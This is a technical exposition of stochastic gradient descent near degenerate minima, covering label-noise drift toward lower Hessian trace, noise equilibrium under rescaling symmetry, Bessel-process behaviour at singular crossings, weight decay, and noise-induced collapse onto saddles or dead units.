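The third column is more realistic, because η times the curvature starts at 1.6, which is not small. The weights overshoot the valley floor at nearly every step, and the error in the product w1·w2 adds to b. Let T be the trace. Once the fast motion has settled, the average of b² is approximately

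2σ²/(2 − ηT),

which is five times σ² at the start and only 1.1 times σ² at the end. The column is still an estimate, since it ignores the effect of these fluctuations on the trace itself. Early in the run they are large: the product w1·w2, whose target is 1, has a standard deviation of about 2. (Gaussian inputs would make the starting point unstable at this learning rate.)

Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, prove that SGD with label noise converges to a stationary point of the sum of the training loss and a penalty on sharp minima. When the learning rate is large, this term penalises large Hessian eigenvalues disproportionately.

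Without label noise, b is proportional to the error in w1·w2, so the drift stops when that error reaches zero. For a run that starts at (4, 0.5) with η = 0.01, Gaussian inputs and one example per batch, Q falls by only about 0.12 per cent on average before the run reaches the hyperbola, and then stays constant. Label noise with σ = 1 would reduce Q by the same amount in about 12 steps and would continue to reduce it.

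### The theorem of Li, Wang and Arora

Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, extend this picture to general losses and noise covariances. They build on Katzenberger's 1991 theorem on random processes that are strongly pulled towards a surface. Their main tool is a map Φ, which sends any weights to the point where noiseless, continuous-time gradient descent from those weights would end. In model A, that is the point on the hyperbola with the same sign pattern and Q. The gradient term cannot change Φ, so following Φ instead of the weights removes the fast pull and leaves only the slow motion.

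The theorem needs the following conditions:

- The loss has three continuous derivatives, and near the run its local minima form a smooth surface Γ.
- At every point of Γ, the rank of the Hessian H equals the number of directions perpendicular to Γ. The loss must therefore rise quadratically in each of those directions.
- Noiseless descent from anywhere in some neighbourhood of Γ ends on Γ, and the limiting process never leaves that neighbourhood.

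Under these conditions, the position of SGD after t/η² steps converges in distribution, as η goes to zero, to the position at time t of a process Y that stays on Γ. Let Σ be the covariance of the batch gradient. Split it into a part Σ∥ along Γ, a part Σ⊥ across it and a mixed part Σ× that links the two. The limiting equation is

dY = Σ∥^(1/2)·dW − ½·H⁺·D[Σ∥]·dt − P·D[H⁺Σ×]·dt − ½·P·D[K]·dt.

Here W is a Brownian motion, P projects onto the directions along Γ, and H⁺ inverts H in the directions where H is not zero. D[S] is the sum of Sᵢⱼ·∂ᵢ∂ⱼ∇L over i and j. The matrix K solves HK + KH = Σ⊥, so ηK is the covariance of the fast excursions.

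Noise along Γ produces a random walk, and the second term only keeps that walk on the curved surface. The mixed noise produces a separate drift. The last term is the drift caused by excursions across the valley.

For label noise Σ equals c·H with c = σ²/B, provided that the noise has the same variance for every example. Noise along Γ is then zero, K is c/2 times the identity across the valley, and the equation reduces to

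dY/dt = −(c/4)·P·∇tr(H).

The limit is now deterministic. The weights move along Γ in the direction that lowers the trace of the Hessian fastest. In model A this gives dQ/dt = −c·Q, which agrees with the exact identity for small η.

Blanc and colleagues (2020) had already found this drift, but their analysis covered only η^(−1.6) steps, during which the trace falls by an amount of order η^0.4. For η = 0.001, that is about 63,000 steps and a change of about 0.06, up to constants. The theorem covers the roughly one million steps over which the trace changes by an amount of order one.

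Isotropic noise gives a different limit, a Brownian motion on Γ with a drift towards points where the product of the non-zero curvatures is small. Li and colleagues print this drift as −½ times the gradient of the logarithm of that product, but their own general equation gives −¼. The value −¼ also reproduces the Gibbs weight on the hyperbola, which is one over the square root of the curvature. The correction halves the drift without changing its direction. With either coefficient, the weights keep wandering over the whole curve rather than settling at its flattest point as they do under label noise.

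### What a lower trace can buy

Li and colleagues also give a case in which the drift improves generalisation. Their model is linear in its inputs, but each effective weight θⱼ is a difference of squares, uⱼ² − vⱼ². The trace of the Hessian is a weighted sum of the terms uⱼ² + vⱼ², and the smallest value each term can take for a given θⱼ is |θⱼ|. Minimising the trace therefore minimises a weighted sum of the absolute values |θⱼ|, which statisticians have long done to find solutions with few non-zero weights.

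Suppose that only κ of the d true weights are non-zero. With label noise, SGD recovers them from on the order of κ·log d examples, starting from almost any initial weights. Gradient descent from very large initial weights needs on the order of d examples. With 1,000 examples and 10,000 weights, this gradient descent has an expected squared error at least 90 per cent as large as that of a model that always outputs zero.

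At the sparse solution, most of the uⱼ and vⱼ are zero, and the rank of the Hessian drops from the number of examples to κ. The theorem's rank condition fails at this solution, which is where the drift leads, so Li and colleagues had to analyse the limiting flow separately to show that it converges there.

### Where the assumptions fail

The same condition excludes singular points. At the crossing in model A with c = 0, the Hessian's rank drops from 1 to 0, and the smoothness condition also fails. Motion at such a crossing needs separate treatment. In model B, the line w1 = 0 is smooth, but the rank condition fails along all of it because the Hessian is zero there.

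The drift formula can also stop being useful on nearly singular sets, although the theorem formally applies to them. The formula is useful only if relaxation across the valley is much faster than motion along it, so the curvature must be well above ησ²/B. On the hyperbola with c = 0.01, the curvature falls to 0.02 at the flattest points. With η = 0.1, σ = 1 and B = 1, the threshold is 0.1, so the two time scales become comparable before the weights reach those points. A learning rate far below 0.02 would restore the separation, but the drift would then take thousands of steps.

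### Dropout, label noise and mini-batches

How fast the weights move along the minimum set depends strongly on where the noise enters. *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection* (Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier, 2026) compares common kinds of noise under assumptions close to those of Li and colleagues, plus a positive lower bound on all the non-zero curvatures. In the table, σ² is the variance of whichever noise is used.

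| Noise | Steps needed for visible motion | Effect on the minimum set |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 1/(ησ²) | lowers the extra average loss that dropout causes |
| Label noise | 1/(η²σ²) | lowers the trace of the Hessian |
| Isotropic noise | 1/(η²σ²) | random motion with a bias towards low curvature |
| Mini-batch noise alone | more than either | none on these time scales |

For η = 0.01 and σ² = 0.1, dropout needs about 1,000 steps and label noise about 100,000.

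Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each step. This adds a term proportional to σ² to the average loss. The term varies along the minimum set, and SGD moves the weights along the set to reduce it. Averaging over noisy labels only adds a constant to the loss, so label noise can move the weights along the set only through the excursions it causes away from it, and the resulting drift has an extra factor of η.

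Dropout and label noise also favour different solutions. Suppose a network has two hidden units with two weights each, and the products of their weights, p1 and p2, must add up to 1. Dropout adds ½·σ²·(p1² + p2²) to the average loss, which is smallest when p1 = p2 = ½. Label noise lowers the sum of all four squared weights. For given p1 and p2, the smallest possible sum is 2·(|p1| + |p2|), which equals 2 whenever neither product is negative. Label noise therefore balances the weights within each unit but doesn't favour using both units over using one. In model A, which has a single unit, the extra loss from dropout depends only on w1·w2, so dropout produces no drift along the hyperbola on its time scale.

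The behaviour of Q without label noise is a special case of Shalova and colleagues' result for mini-batches. Every example has zero gradient on the zero-loss set, so the limiting process stays at the point noiseless descent would have reached. They conclude that good generalisation may require some additional source of noise.

The proof covers a slightly unusual form of SGD, in which each example enters a batch independently, so the batch size varies. This probably matters little, since the argument depends on the gradients being zero and not on how SGD draws the batch. The restriction to the limit of small steps matters more. At ordinary learning rates, mini-batch noise can still influence which point a run reaches while the loss is well above zero. The theorem also does not apply if the network cannot fit every example.

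When label noise is also present, mini-batching speeds up the drift without changing its direction. Shalova and colleagues give the factor as √(1 + σ²) when both noises have variance σ², but the covariance in their proof implies 1 + σ². The factor 1 + σ² also agrees with the identity for Q, in which the drift is proportional to 1/B.

### Noise equilibrium under rescaling

Model A has the same rescaling symmetry as ReLU units. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows that such symmetries determine the drift even when the noise is not proportional to the Hessian.

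Let u and w be two groups of weights with this symmetry, such as the outgoing and incoming weights of a ReLU unit, and let g_u and g_w be their batch gradients. The difference |u|² − |w|² stays constant under gradient descent in continuous time. One step of SGD changes it by exactly

η²·(|g_u|² − |g_w|²),

of which the identity for Q is a special case. The drift stops when the two groups have gradients of equal mean square size. The weights themselves need not be equal.

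There is usually exactly one such point on each curve of equivalent weights. Multiplying u by s, with w divided by s to compensate, divides g_u by s and multiplies g_w by s, so the difference in mean squares falls steadily as s grows and crosses zero once, at

s⁴ = E|g_u|²/E|g_w|².

The drift always leads towards this point, which Ziyin and colleagues call a noise equilibrium. The sum of the two mean squares is also smallest there, so it is the point on the curve with the least gradient noise.

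At a minimum that fits every example exactly, both gradients vanish and SGD favours no point on the curve over another. Ziyin and colleagues argue that such minima are irrelevant to large language models because the available text far exceeds what the models can fit. Some other symmetries have no finite equilibrium. For example, if a layer's output does not depend on the overall scale of its weights, as is common after normalisation, SGD makes the weights grow without limit unless weight decay prevents this.

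### When the equilibrium is sharp

With one output, the equilibrium under label noise of constant variance is the flattest point on the curve, because the gradient noise is proportional to the Hessian. With several outputs this can fail. Give model A a second output, so that the network computes (u1·w·z, u2·w·z). Let the target be (z, 0) plus label noise with variances σ1² and σ2². At a minimum u1·w = 1 and u2 = 0, and the trace of the Hessian is u1² + 2·w². The gradients balance when

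w²·(σ1² + σ2²) = u1²·σ1².

| σ2²/σ1² | u1² at equilibrium | w² at equilibrium | Trace of the Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 2.83 (the lowest possible) |
| 99 | 10 | 0.1 | 10.2 |

Noise in the second output enters the gradient of u2 in proportion to w. SGD reduces this noise by shrinking w, so u1 must grow to keep their product at 1. If the second output is much noisier than the first, a run that starts at the flattest minimum therefore moves to a sharper one, and the sharpness has no upper limit.

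This does not contradict the result that label noise lowers the trace. That result requires Σ = c·H, which fails here because the noise differs between outputs, but the more general limiting equation still applies.

Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, reach the same conclusion in an exactly solvable model. In this model, SGD is biased toward a flat minimum if and only if the label noise is equally strong in all output dimensions, and a strong imbalance can make the solution arbitrarily sharp. They report the same dependence in controlled experiments with fully connected networks, recurrent networks and transformers.

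Ziyin and colleagues obtained both flatter and sharper solutions in two-layer linear networks by varying the distribution of the inputs, and they deny any causal link between SGD and flatness. Their formulas support a narrower claim, because when the label noise is equal across outputs, the equilibrium condition is the same as the condition for the lowest trace among networks that compute the same function, whatever the input distribution. Uneven inputs do change how the total weight divides between the layers and how sharp the flattest available solution is.

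Their experiments confirm that the equilibrium matters in practice. In matrix factorisation, SGD converged to the predicted balance, while gradient descent from the same initial weights ended more than an order of magnitude away from it. In another run, training from a standard random initialisation diverged at a learning rate of 0.008, but was stable at that rate after 5,000 steps at 0.001. Noise had moved the weights to a flatter region during those steps, which may partly explain why engineers warm up the learning rate.

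The prediction also held approximately in networks to which the symmetry does not strictly apply. A two-layer tanh network learned to reproduce 40-dimensional inputs, with noise of variance 5 in the first output and 1 in the others. After 10,000 steps, the relation between its two layers closely matched the formula for linear networks when trained with SGD, but not when trained with gradient descent.

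## What happens at a singular point when the noise does not vanish

The theorems about drift along a smooth set of minima require positive curvature across the valley, so they do not apply at a crossing, where that curvature falls to zero. In August 2026, Larsson of Carnegie Mellon University proposed a description of the motion there for isotropic noise. In this description, noise pulls the weights towards the crossing, and the pull grows without limit as they get closer. In the limit of zero temperature, the weights either stop at the crossing or move onto a more degenerate branch. Label noise also drives the weights towards the crossing in both example models, but in model B it never moves them onto the more degenerate line.

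### The pull along a widening valley

Larsson studies Langevin dynamics in the form

dX = −β·∇V(X)·dt + √2·dU,

where V is the loss above its minimum, β is the inverse temperature and U is a standard Brownian motion. SGD with learning rate η and isotropic noise of variance s²/B in each direction corresponds to β = 2B/(ηs²), with each step taking time η²s²/(2B). For η = 0.01 and s²/B = 1, β is 200 and one unit of time is 20,000 steps.

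The main example is V = x1^(2k1)·x2^(2k2), with positive integers k1 and k2. The choice k1 = k2 = 1 gives model A with c = 0, and k1 = 2, k2 = 1 gives model B. (Both models have an extra factor of ½, which does not affect the pull.)

Suppose a run starts on the x1-axis, away from the origin. The gradient keeps x2 within a distance of order β^(−1/(2k2)) of zero. For large β, x2 fluctuates much faster than x1 moves, so we can treat x1 as fixed and let x2 settle into its Gibbs distribution for that x1. Integrating by parts then shows that the average of βV over this distribution is 1/(2k2) at every x1.

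The force on x1 is −β·∂V/∂x1, which equals −2k1·βV/x1. Putting in the average of βV gives

dx1 = −(k1/k2)·(1/x1)·dt + √2·dU.

The force points towards the origin because the valley widens in that direction. It does not depend on β, because a lower temperature makes the excursions smaller but makes the gradient act on them more strongly by the same factor.

For k2 = 1, the force agrees with the isotropic drift of Li and colleagues if its coefficient is the corrected −¼.

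### Bessel processes

A Bessel process of dimension δ is the distance R between a Brownian motion in δ-dimensional space and the origin. In two or more dimensions, random steps tend to increase this distance, because more directions lead outwards than inwards. With the time scale used here, the equation away from zero is

dR = ((δ − 1)/R)·dt + √2·dU.

The equation makes sense for fractional and negative δ too, although no such space exists. Below δ = 1 the drift points inwards. Comparing it with the equation for x1 shows that the distance from the crossing is a Bessel process of dimension

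δ = 1 − k1/k2.

The behaviour at zero depends on δ. *Projections of scaled Bessel processes* (2018) states that a squared Bessel process with δ between 0 and 2 visits zero but leaves immediately, while one with δ = 0 stays there. *A survey and some generalizations of Bessel processes* (Göing-Jaeschke and Yor, 2003) also treats negative dimensions, which give a still stronger inward drift. In Larsson's heuristic, the process then cannot continue along the axis on which it arrived.

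### Model A: the run stops at the crossing

With k1 = k2 the dimension is 0 on both axes, so the run moves along its axis until it reaches the origin and stops there. *Squared Bessel processes of positive and negative dimension* (Pitman and Winkel, 2018) shows that for δ ≤ 0 the time from distance x to zero is distributed as x²/(2G), where G is gamma-distributed with shape 1 − δ/2. This formula uses the standard convention, in which the noise term is dU. Larsson's process has √2·dU instead and runs twice as fast, so the time becomes x²/(4G).

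For δ = 0, G is exponential with mean one, and the probability of reaching the crossing by time t is

exp(−x²/(4t)).

The table gives this probability for a start at distance 1. For comparison, it also gives the values for Brownian motion without any pull and for the less degenerate axis of model B, where δ = −1.

| Time t | No pull | Model A (δ = 0) | Model B, axis w2 = 0 (δ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
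| 0.1 | 2.5% | 8% | 17% |
| 1 | 48% | 78% | 92% |
| 10 | 82% | 97.5% | 99.7% |

In model A, half the runs arrive by t = 0.36, or about 7,200 steps for the learning rate and noise above. Runs that start twice as far away take four times as long. The step count is only approximate, because the formula assumes a central region much smaller than the one at β = 200, where the two valleys merge about 0.3 from the origin.

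A few runs take an extremely long time to reach the crossing, and the mean arrival time is infinite. The average of x² over all runs does not decrease. By t = 25, 99 per cent of the runs that started at distance 1 have stopped at the crossing, but the remaining 1 per cent have a mean square distance of about 100.

This helps explain an experiment that seems to contradict the pull. In *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023) trained model A on targets equal to the input plus noise, so that c = 1. The difference w1² − w2² stayed constant under gradient descent and decayed to zero under SGD, but it diverged when they added isotropic noise to gradient descent. They attribute the divergence to diffusion along the valley. The weights are pulled towards the flattest point of the hyperbola, but the pull, which is again close to −1/x far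 out, is too weak to confine them. With c = 1, there is also no crossing where they could stop.

For small non-zero c, the pull is still close to −1/x at distances well above √c. A minimum set that nearly crosses itself can therefore attract the weights from a distance almost as strongly as a true crossing, but it does not trap them once they reach the bend.

### Model B: the run changes lines

On the axis w2 = 0 of model B, the pull is −2/w1, twice as strong as in model A. The mean time to reach the origin from distance x is now finite and equals x²/2.

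The origin also lies on the more degenerate line w1 = 0. On this line, w1 is the fast variable, the pull on w2 is only −½/w2, and the dimension is ½. A run that reaches the origin therefore continues along this line in either direction. It keeps returning to the origin but never stays there. Its long-run density along the line is proportional to 1/√|w2|, which matches the Gibbs measure.

Runs therefore get stuck at the singular point in model A, but in model B they can pass through it, moving from λ = 1/2 to λ = 1/4. In the zero-temperature limit, runs that pass through do not return.

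### The general theorem

Extending this argument to an arbitrary real-analytic loss is difficult. The minimum set can have very complicated geometry, and no ordinary stochastic differential equation describes a Bessel process of dimension below 1 through its visits to zero. Larsson therefore works with Dirichlet forms. For a smooth function f of the weights, the Dirichlet form of the Langevin process is

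E(f, f) = ∫ |∇f|²·exp(−βV) dx.

It is half the mean squared change in f per unit of time, averaged over positions with Gibbs weights. This rate for every suitable f, together with the weights, determines the process.

The theorem divides the minimum set within a bounded region into strata, each containing all the points with the same λ and m. Deeper strata are more degenerate. The deepest stratum is the crossing in model A and the whole line w1 = 0 in model B.

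For each stratum, Larsson considers functions that vanish near all deeper strata and near the edge of the region, and whose gradients point along the stratum. For these functions,

β^λ·(log β)^(1−m)·E(f, f) → ∫ |∇f|² dμ as β → ∞,

where the integral on the right runs over the stratum and μ is the limit of the Gibbs weights after the same rescaling. The limit is again a Dirichlet form, so it belongs to a continuous random motion on the stratum. That motion can leave the stratum only at the edge of the region or by reaching a deeper stratum.

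The weight μ also indicates how strong the pull is. Along the axes of model A, μ is proportional to 1/|x|, so any stretch that touches the crossing has infinite total weight. On the less degenerate axis of model B, μ is proportional to 1/w1², which diverges faster. On the line w1 = 0, μ is proportional to 1/√|w2|, so the total weight near the crossing is finite. Larsson interprets infinite weight next to a deeper stratum as a sign that the pull is strong enough for absorption. He expects the weight to be infinite around every such boundary point but has not proved it.

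### How far the descent goes

The theorem suggests that a run descends through deeper and deeper strata. According to Larsson, it should end in the deepest stratum that it can reach by continuous motion through the minimum set. If this means any path through the set, the claim is too strong, as a slightly larger example shows. Take

V = w1²·(1 − w1)⁴·w2².

A simple model of a surplus tanh unit has an incoming weight w1 and an outgoing weight w2. The unit outputs zero at w1 = 0 and duplicates another unit at w1 = 1. The loss is minimized along the lines w2 = 0, w1 = 0 and w1 = 1. The line w1 = 1 is the most degenerate, with λ = 1/4.

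A run that starts on the axis w2 = 0, halfway between the two lines, is pulled in both directions. The heuristic predicts a 69 per cent chance that it reaches w1 = 1 first and then stays on that line, and a 31 per cent chance that it reaches the origin first. The landscape near the origin is that of model A, so a run that reaches the origin stops there, with λ = 1/2, although a continuous path of minima still leads to the deeper line. So even in the limit, the random path can determine which singularity a run ends at.

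### What remains unproved

Larsson proves that the Dirichlet forms converge for functions confined to one stratum at a time, but not that the distribution of the Langevin process converges to the proposed motion. Because these functions vanish near deeper strata, the theorem also cannot establish what a run does when it reaches one. Joining the motions on different strata into one process remains an open problem, although the two-dimensional example makes the answer look plausible.

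The method relies on isotropic noise and does not directly apply to noise whose covariance equals the Hessian, the case closest to label noise. It also requires a real-analytic loss, which excludes networks with ReLU units.

This theorem also differs from singular learning theory in its setting. Larsson fixes the training set and lets the learning rate go to zero, whereas Watanabe's theory uses the population loss and lets the amount of data grow. For a smooth network that can fit a typical training set exactly, the zero-loss set has no singular points and only one stratum. Larsson asks whether a similar theory could cover sets of parameters that nearly minimise the loss. The pull persists at small c, which suggests that it could.

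### Absorption and slow gathering

In the zero-temperature limit, nearly every run in model A stops at the crossing within a few units of time. Yet at β = 10⁶, only 42 per cent of the Gibbs measure's weight lies within 0.1 of the crossing. The results differ because they take the limits in a different order. Runs stop at the crossing when β goes to infinity over a fixed period, whereas the Gibbs measure describes the behaviour at a fixed β over unlimited time.

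At finite β the pull does not grow without limit. It levels off at a distance of about β^(−1/4), where the arms of the cross merge, and a run inside this central region eventually wanders out again. To estimate how long that takes, divide the Gibbs weight inside distance x by the weight per unit length at x, and integrate the result from 0 to 1. For V = w1²·w2² and large β, the mean time from the crossing to distance 1 is approximately

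(log β)/8.

The holding time is 1.7 units of time for β = 10⁶ and 3.5 for β = 10¹², so dividing the temperature by a million only about doubles it. It grows as slowly as the Gibbs weight because both depend on the logarithm of β.

The finite holding time also changes the result for the tanh example. A run that stopped at the origin would leave after a time proportional to log β and could then reach the line w1 = 1.

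The trap in model B is much stronger. If the weights stay within a bounded region, the mean time to travel from the line w1 = 0 back to a fixed distance along the other axis grows in proportion to β^(1/4) for large β. Dividing the temperature by a million therefore multiplies this time by about 32. Isotropic noise favours a smaller λ far more strongly than a larger multiplicity.

### Label noise at the same crossings

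Label noise produces no gradient noise along the axes, so the Bessel calculation does not apply. In model A, the exact identity for w1² − w2² replaces it. Each step multiplies w1 + w2 by 1 − ηb and w1 − w2 by 1 + ηb, where b is again the batch average of the residual times the input. Multiplying these two factors gives the factor 1 − η²b² in the identity.

On an axis with c = 0, the mean of b² is about σ²/B, so the surviving weight shrinks by a fraction η²σ²/(2B) per step. For η = 0.01 and σ²/B = 1, it halves about every 14,000 steps until it is about as large as the fluctuations of the other weight, which have a standard deviation of about 0.07.

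After that, both weights fluctuate but still tend to zero. Near the crossing, the mean of b is close to zero, so on a logarithmic scale the changes of first order in ηb mostly cancel over time, while the terms −½η²b² add up in both w1 + w2 and w1 − w2. Both weights eventually shrink exponentially, and the gradient noise vanishes with them.

Under isotropic noise, a run reaches the central region around the crossing in finite time and later leaves it. Under label noise, the weights never reach the crossing exactly, but they stay near it at any ordinary learning rate, not only in the zero-temperature limit.

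Larsson's theorem excludes ReLU networks, but something similar happens to their surplus units. Ziyin and colleagues study a two-layer ReLU network with label noise in every output direction. They prove that for every unit active on some inputs, the noise matrices that control the balance between incoming and outgoing weights have full rank. If a surplus unit's outgoing weights stay near zero, its balance equation implies that its incoming weights shrink.

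In model B the corresponding identity is

w1² − 2·w2² → (1 − 2η²b²w1²)·(w1² − 2·w2²).

At (a, 0), a² therefore falls by a fraction 2η²σ²a²/B per step. The motion slows as a shrinks, and a eventually becomes proportional to one over the square root of the number of steps. With the same learning rate and noise, going from a = 1 to a = 1/4 takes about 75,000 steps, compared with 28,000 in model A.

The identity also prevents a run from switching lines, which it can do under isotropic noise. Unless a single step is very large, the factor in brackets is positive, so w1² − 2·w2² keeps its sign. A run on the less degenerate axis therefore approaches the crossing but cannot pass through it onto the line w1 = 0.

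Label noise has no effect at points on that line, where ∇f is zero, but it speeds up the approach from nearby. Each step multiplies w1 by 1 − 2ηb·w2, and these random factors shrink w1 exponentially in the long run. Without noise, w1 shrinks only as one over the square root of the number of steps.

### Four kinds of noise on two landscapes

The table compares the outcomes for small learning rates. Model A has c = 0, and "mini-batch only" means the targets have no label noise.

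| Noise | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | stops on the axis it reaches | stops on the axis w2 = 0 or approaches the line w1 = 0, depending on the start |
| Mini-batch only | stops on an axis, slightly closer to the crossing | as without noise, apart from a small shift during the descent |
| Label noise | both weights shrink exponentially towards the crossing | slides ever more slowly along w2 = 0 towards the crossing; does not move along w1 = 0 |
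| Isotropic | reaches the crossing region, stays for a time proportional to log β, then leaves | changes from w2 = 0 to w1 = 0 and keeps moving along that line |

Only isotropic noise produces the transfer to smaller λ that Larsson's theorem suggests, and ordinary SGD noise is not isotropic. Label noise gives the stronger attraction to the singular point in model A, where λ is the same at every minimum. These results make it hard to claim that gradient noise generally moves SGD toward low λ. They also show that weak noise can have a large effect if it acts for long enough. Ziyin and colleagues emphasise that reducing the noise delays the decay of w1² − w2² but does not change its final value as long as some noise remains.

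### Weight decay

Engineers usually train with weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero in proportion to its size. Larsson includes it by adding a term −γX·dt to the Langevin equation and holding γ fixed as β goes to infinity. The strata and their order do not change. The only difference in the limit is that μ gains a factor exp(−γ·|x|²/2), which adds a pull along the stratum towards smaller weights.

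In an online discussion of singular learning theory, a sceptic argued that weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, removes the degeneracy altogether. In a small tanh network, the sceptic had found zero eigenvalues of the Hessian at the minimum, which disappeared after adding the penalty. A respondent agreed that the penalty breaks the symmetries and curves the valleys, but argued that the original singularities should still shape the landscape at larger scales, and that some degeneracies come from the true function and survive the penalty.

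Both positions are partly right, as Model A shows. When c = 0, adding the penalty ½μ·(w1² + w2²), where μ now stands for the strength of the weight decay, leaves the origin as the only minimum. Both eigenvalues of the Hessian there equal μ, and λ rises from 1/2 to 1. The minimum is now nondegenerate, so the sceptic is correct on the strict definition.

At a tolerance ε well above μ, the parameters with low loss still form a cross, because the penalty cuts off the arms only at a distance of about √(2ε/μ). The thermal excess loss is of order 1/β, so the parameters within that tolerance form a cross when the product βμ (Larsson's γ) is small. If γ stays fixed as β grows, the weight decay μ = γ/β becomes negligible relative to the loss and the singularities remain, whereas they disappear in the limit if μ stays fixed.

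For example, a learning rate of 0.1 with s²/B = 0.01 gives β = 2,000, and a weight decay of μ = 0.0001 then gives γ = 0.2. On an axis of model A, the pull towards the crossing is 1/x and the pull from weight decay is γx, so the first is stronger up to a distance of about 2.2. With μ = 0.01, this distance falls to about 0.22, close to the scale at which the arms merge, so little of the singular behaviour would remain.

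Weight decay can also bring the weights to a point that would otherwise be singular. If c = 0.01 and μ = 0.02, the penalty outweighs the benefit of fitting such a small target, and the only minimum is again the origin. The Hessian there has eigenvalues 0.01 and 0.03, so the minimum is not degenerate, but the network's only unit is switched off.

Weight decay and label noise act in the same way along the hyperbola. Ziyin and colleagues show that their contributions to the decay of w1² − w2² add up, and they interpret the bias of SGD in this direction as a form of weight decay. In model A, label noise has the same effect on this difference as a weight decay of ησ²/(2B), which is 0.005 for η = 0.01 and σ²/B = 1. The equivalence holds only for motion along the hyperbola, because weight decay also lowers the product w1·w2 from c to c − μ when c is larger than μ, an error that label noise does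 not introduce.

In networks with several singularities, weight decay can also favour the less degenerate one. In the tanh example with isotropic noise, weight decay pulls the incoming weight w1 towards zero and away from w1 = 1, where the unit would duplicate another. For γ = 10, this lowers from 69 to 26 per cent the probability that a run starting halfway between the lines reaches the more degenerate one first.

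## How vanishing noise traps SGD

With c = 0 in model A, label noise drives both weights to zero, where the average loss is lowest anyway. But noise that vanishes at a point can also draw SGD there when that point is a saddle or even a maximum of the average loss. Whether it does depends on an average of logarithms.

### The mean-logarithm criterion

In one example, a model has a single weight w and batch loss ½·x·w², where the curvature x is 1 or −1.125 with equal probability. The mean curvature is −0.0625, so the average loss has a maximum at w = 0 and full-batch gradient descent moves away from it. Each SGD step multiplies w by 1 − ηx, where η is the learning rate. For η = 0.8, this factor is either 0.2 or 1.9.

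The mean factor is 1.05, so the average of w over many runs grows by 5 per cent per step and after 100 steps is about 130 times its starting value. But a typical run draws each factor about 50 times, which multiplies w by about (0.2 × 1.9)⁵⁰, or 10⁻²¹. Only about six runs in a million end up further from zero than they started, and these few produce all the growth in the average.

The logarithm of |w| changes by ln|1 − ηx| at each step, and over many steps these changes add up to the number of steps times their mean. If the mean is negative, w converges to zero. Here it is about −0.48. For small η, it is approximately

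−ηh − ½η²·(h² + Γ),

where h and Γ are the mean and variance of the batch curvature. The second term is always negative, so in one dimension noise of this kind always favours attraction. At a maximum h is negative, and the noise wins if |h| is less than about ½η·(h² + Γ).

Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima*, proved this criterion for losses of the form ½·x·w² and derived the range of learning rates that trap SGD. For the curvatures above, the range is 0.11 to 1.39. Below it, the gradient moves w away from the maximum despite the noise, and above it, the steps overshoot so far that w diverges. Below the range, escape is fastest at a learning rate of about 0.056, but a typical w still takes about 1,330 steps to grow tenfold, twice as many as with gradient descent at the same rate. A flatter maximum can make escape arbitrarily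 slow at any learning rate up to 1.

In 2,000 simulated runs at η = 0.8 with curvatures of 1 and −2, the weights gathered at the maximum, w = 0. Adding ¼·w⁴ to the loss creates two minima, at about w = ±0.71, but the runs still went to zero, including many that started near a minimum.

The usual proofs that SGD escapes saddle points don't apply here, because they assume that noise still moves the weights at the saddle itself. Changing the optimiser doesn't always help. AMSGrad, a variant of the Adam optimiser, converged to the maximum with and without momentum (a running average of past gradients), while Adam did so only without momentum.

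The same criterion determines which minima SGD can settle at. Consider model A without label noise, with Gaussian inputs and one example per batch, where T = w1² + w2² is the curvature across the hyperbola. Near the hyperbola, each step multiplies the error in w1·w2 by 1 − η·z²·T. The mean square error shrinks only if ηT is below 2/3, but the error of a typical run shrinks if ηT is below about 2.42. At η = 0.1, SGD can therefore settle at minima with T up to about 24, although the mean square error grows wherever T is above 6.7. The minimum at (10, 0.1), where T is about 100, repels nearly every run.

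With several weights, each step multiplies the displacement by a random matrix. The mean logarithm is then replaced by the Lyapunov exponent, which is the long-run growth rate of the logarithm of the displacement's length. *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) proves that SGD is attracted to a point if and only if this exponent is negative. Work by Engel, a mathematician at the University of Amsterdam, uses such an exponent to distinguish stable from unstable global minima. However, applying the exponent to a given network beyond local stability is difficult, according to *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025).

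### Dead and duplicate units

Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, looked for places in real networks where the noise vanishes in this way. They define an invariant set as a set of parameters that SGD never leaves once it is inside, whatever the batches, batch size and learning rate. They study two kinds:

- A hidden unit is dead if its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights are all zero. If the unit outputs zero at zero input, every example's gradient with respect to these weights is then zero.
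- Two units in the same layer are duplicates if they have the same incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights. They then receive the same gradient from every example and stay identical.

A hidden layer of 512 units has 512 invariant sets of the first kind and 130,816 of the second. Inside any of these sets, the network acts like a smaller one, and SGD can still train its remaining weights.

Chen and colleagues call an invariant set attractive if runs that start close enough to it stay close with probability as near to one as desired. With one weight θ and an invariant set at θ = 0, the diffusion approximation of SGD has noise ζ·θ·dU near the set, where ζ² is proportional to η/B. The set attracts if

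L″(0) + ½ζ² > 0,

and repels if the sum is negative. Apart from the small term ½ηh², this is the mean-logarithm criterion for small steps.

With several weights, noise at right angles to the displacement from the set increases the distance from it. Suppose the noise is equally strong in all d directions perpendicular to the set and proportional to the distance from it. The noise then pulls the weights toward the set for d = 1, has no net effect for d = 2 and pushes them away for d = 3 or more. A unit usually has hundreds of weights, so noise can pull it to zero only if the noise acts mainly along the displacement. Chen and colleagues prove a sufficient condition for attraction that accounts for this, but they do not give a necessary one.

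### When noise switches off a useful unit

In model A with a small positive c, the origin is a saddle. The loss curves downward with strength c along the diagonal w1 = w2 and upward with the same strength across it. Each step multiplies w1 + w2 by 1 − ηb and w1 − w2 by 1 + ηb, where b is the batch average of the residual times the input. Near the origin b has mean −c and, with label noise, variance of about σ²/B. For small c, both combinations shrink if

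c < θ*, where θ* = ησ²/(2B).

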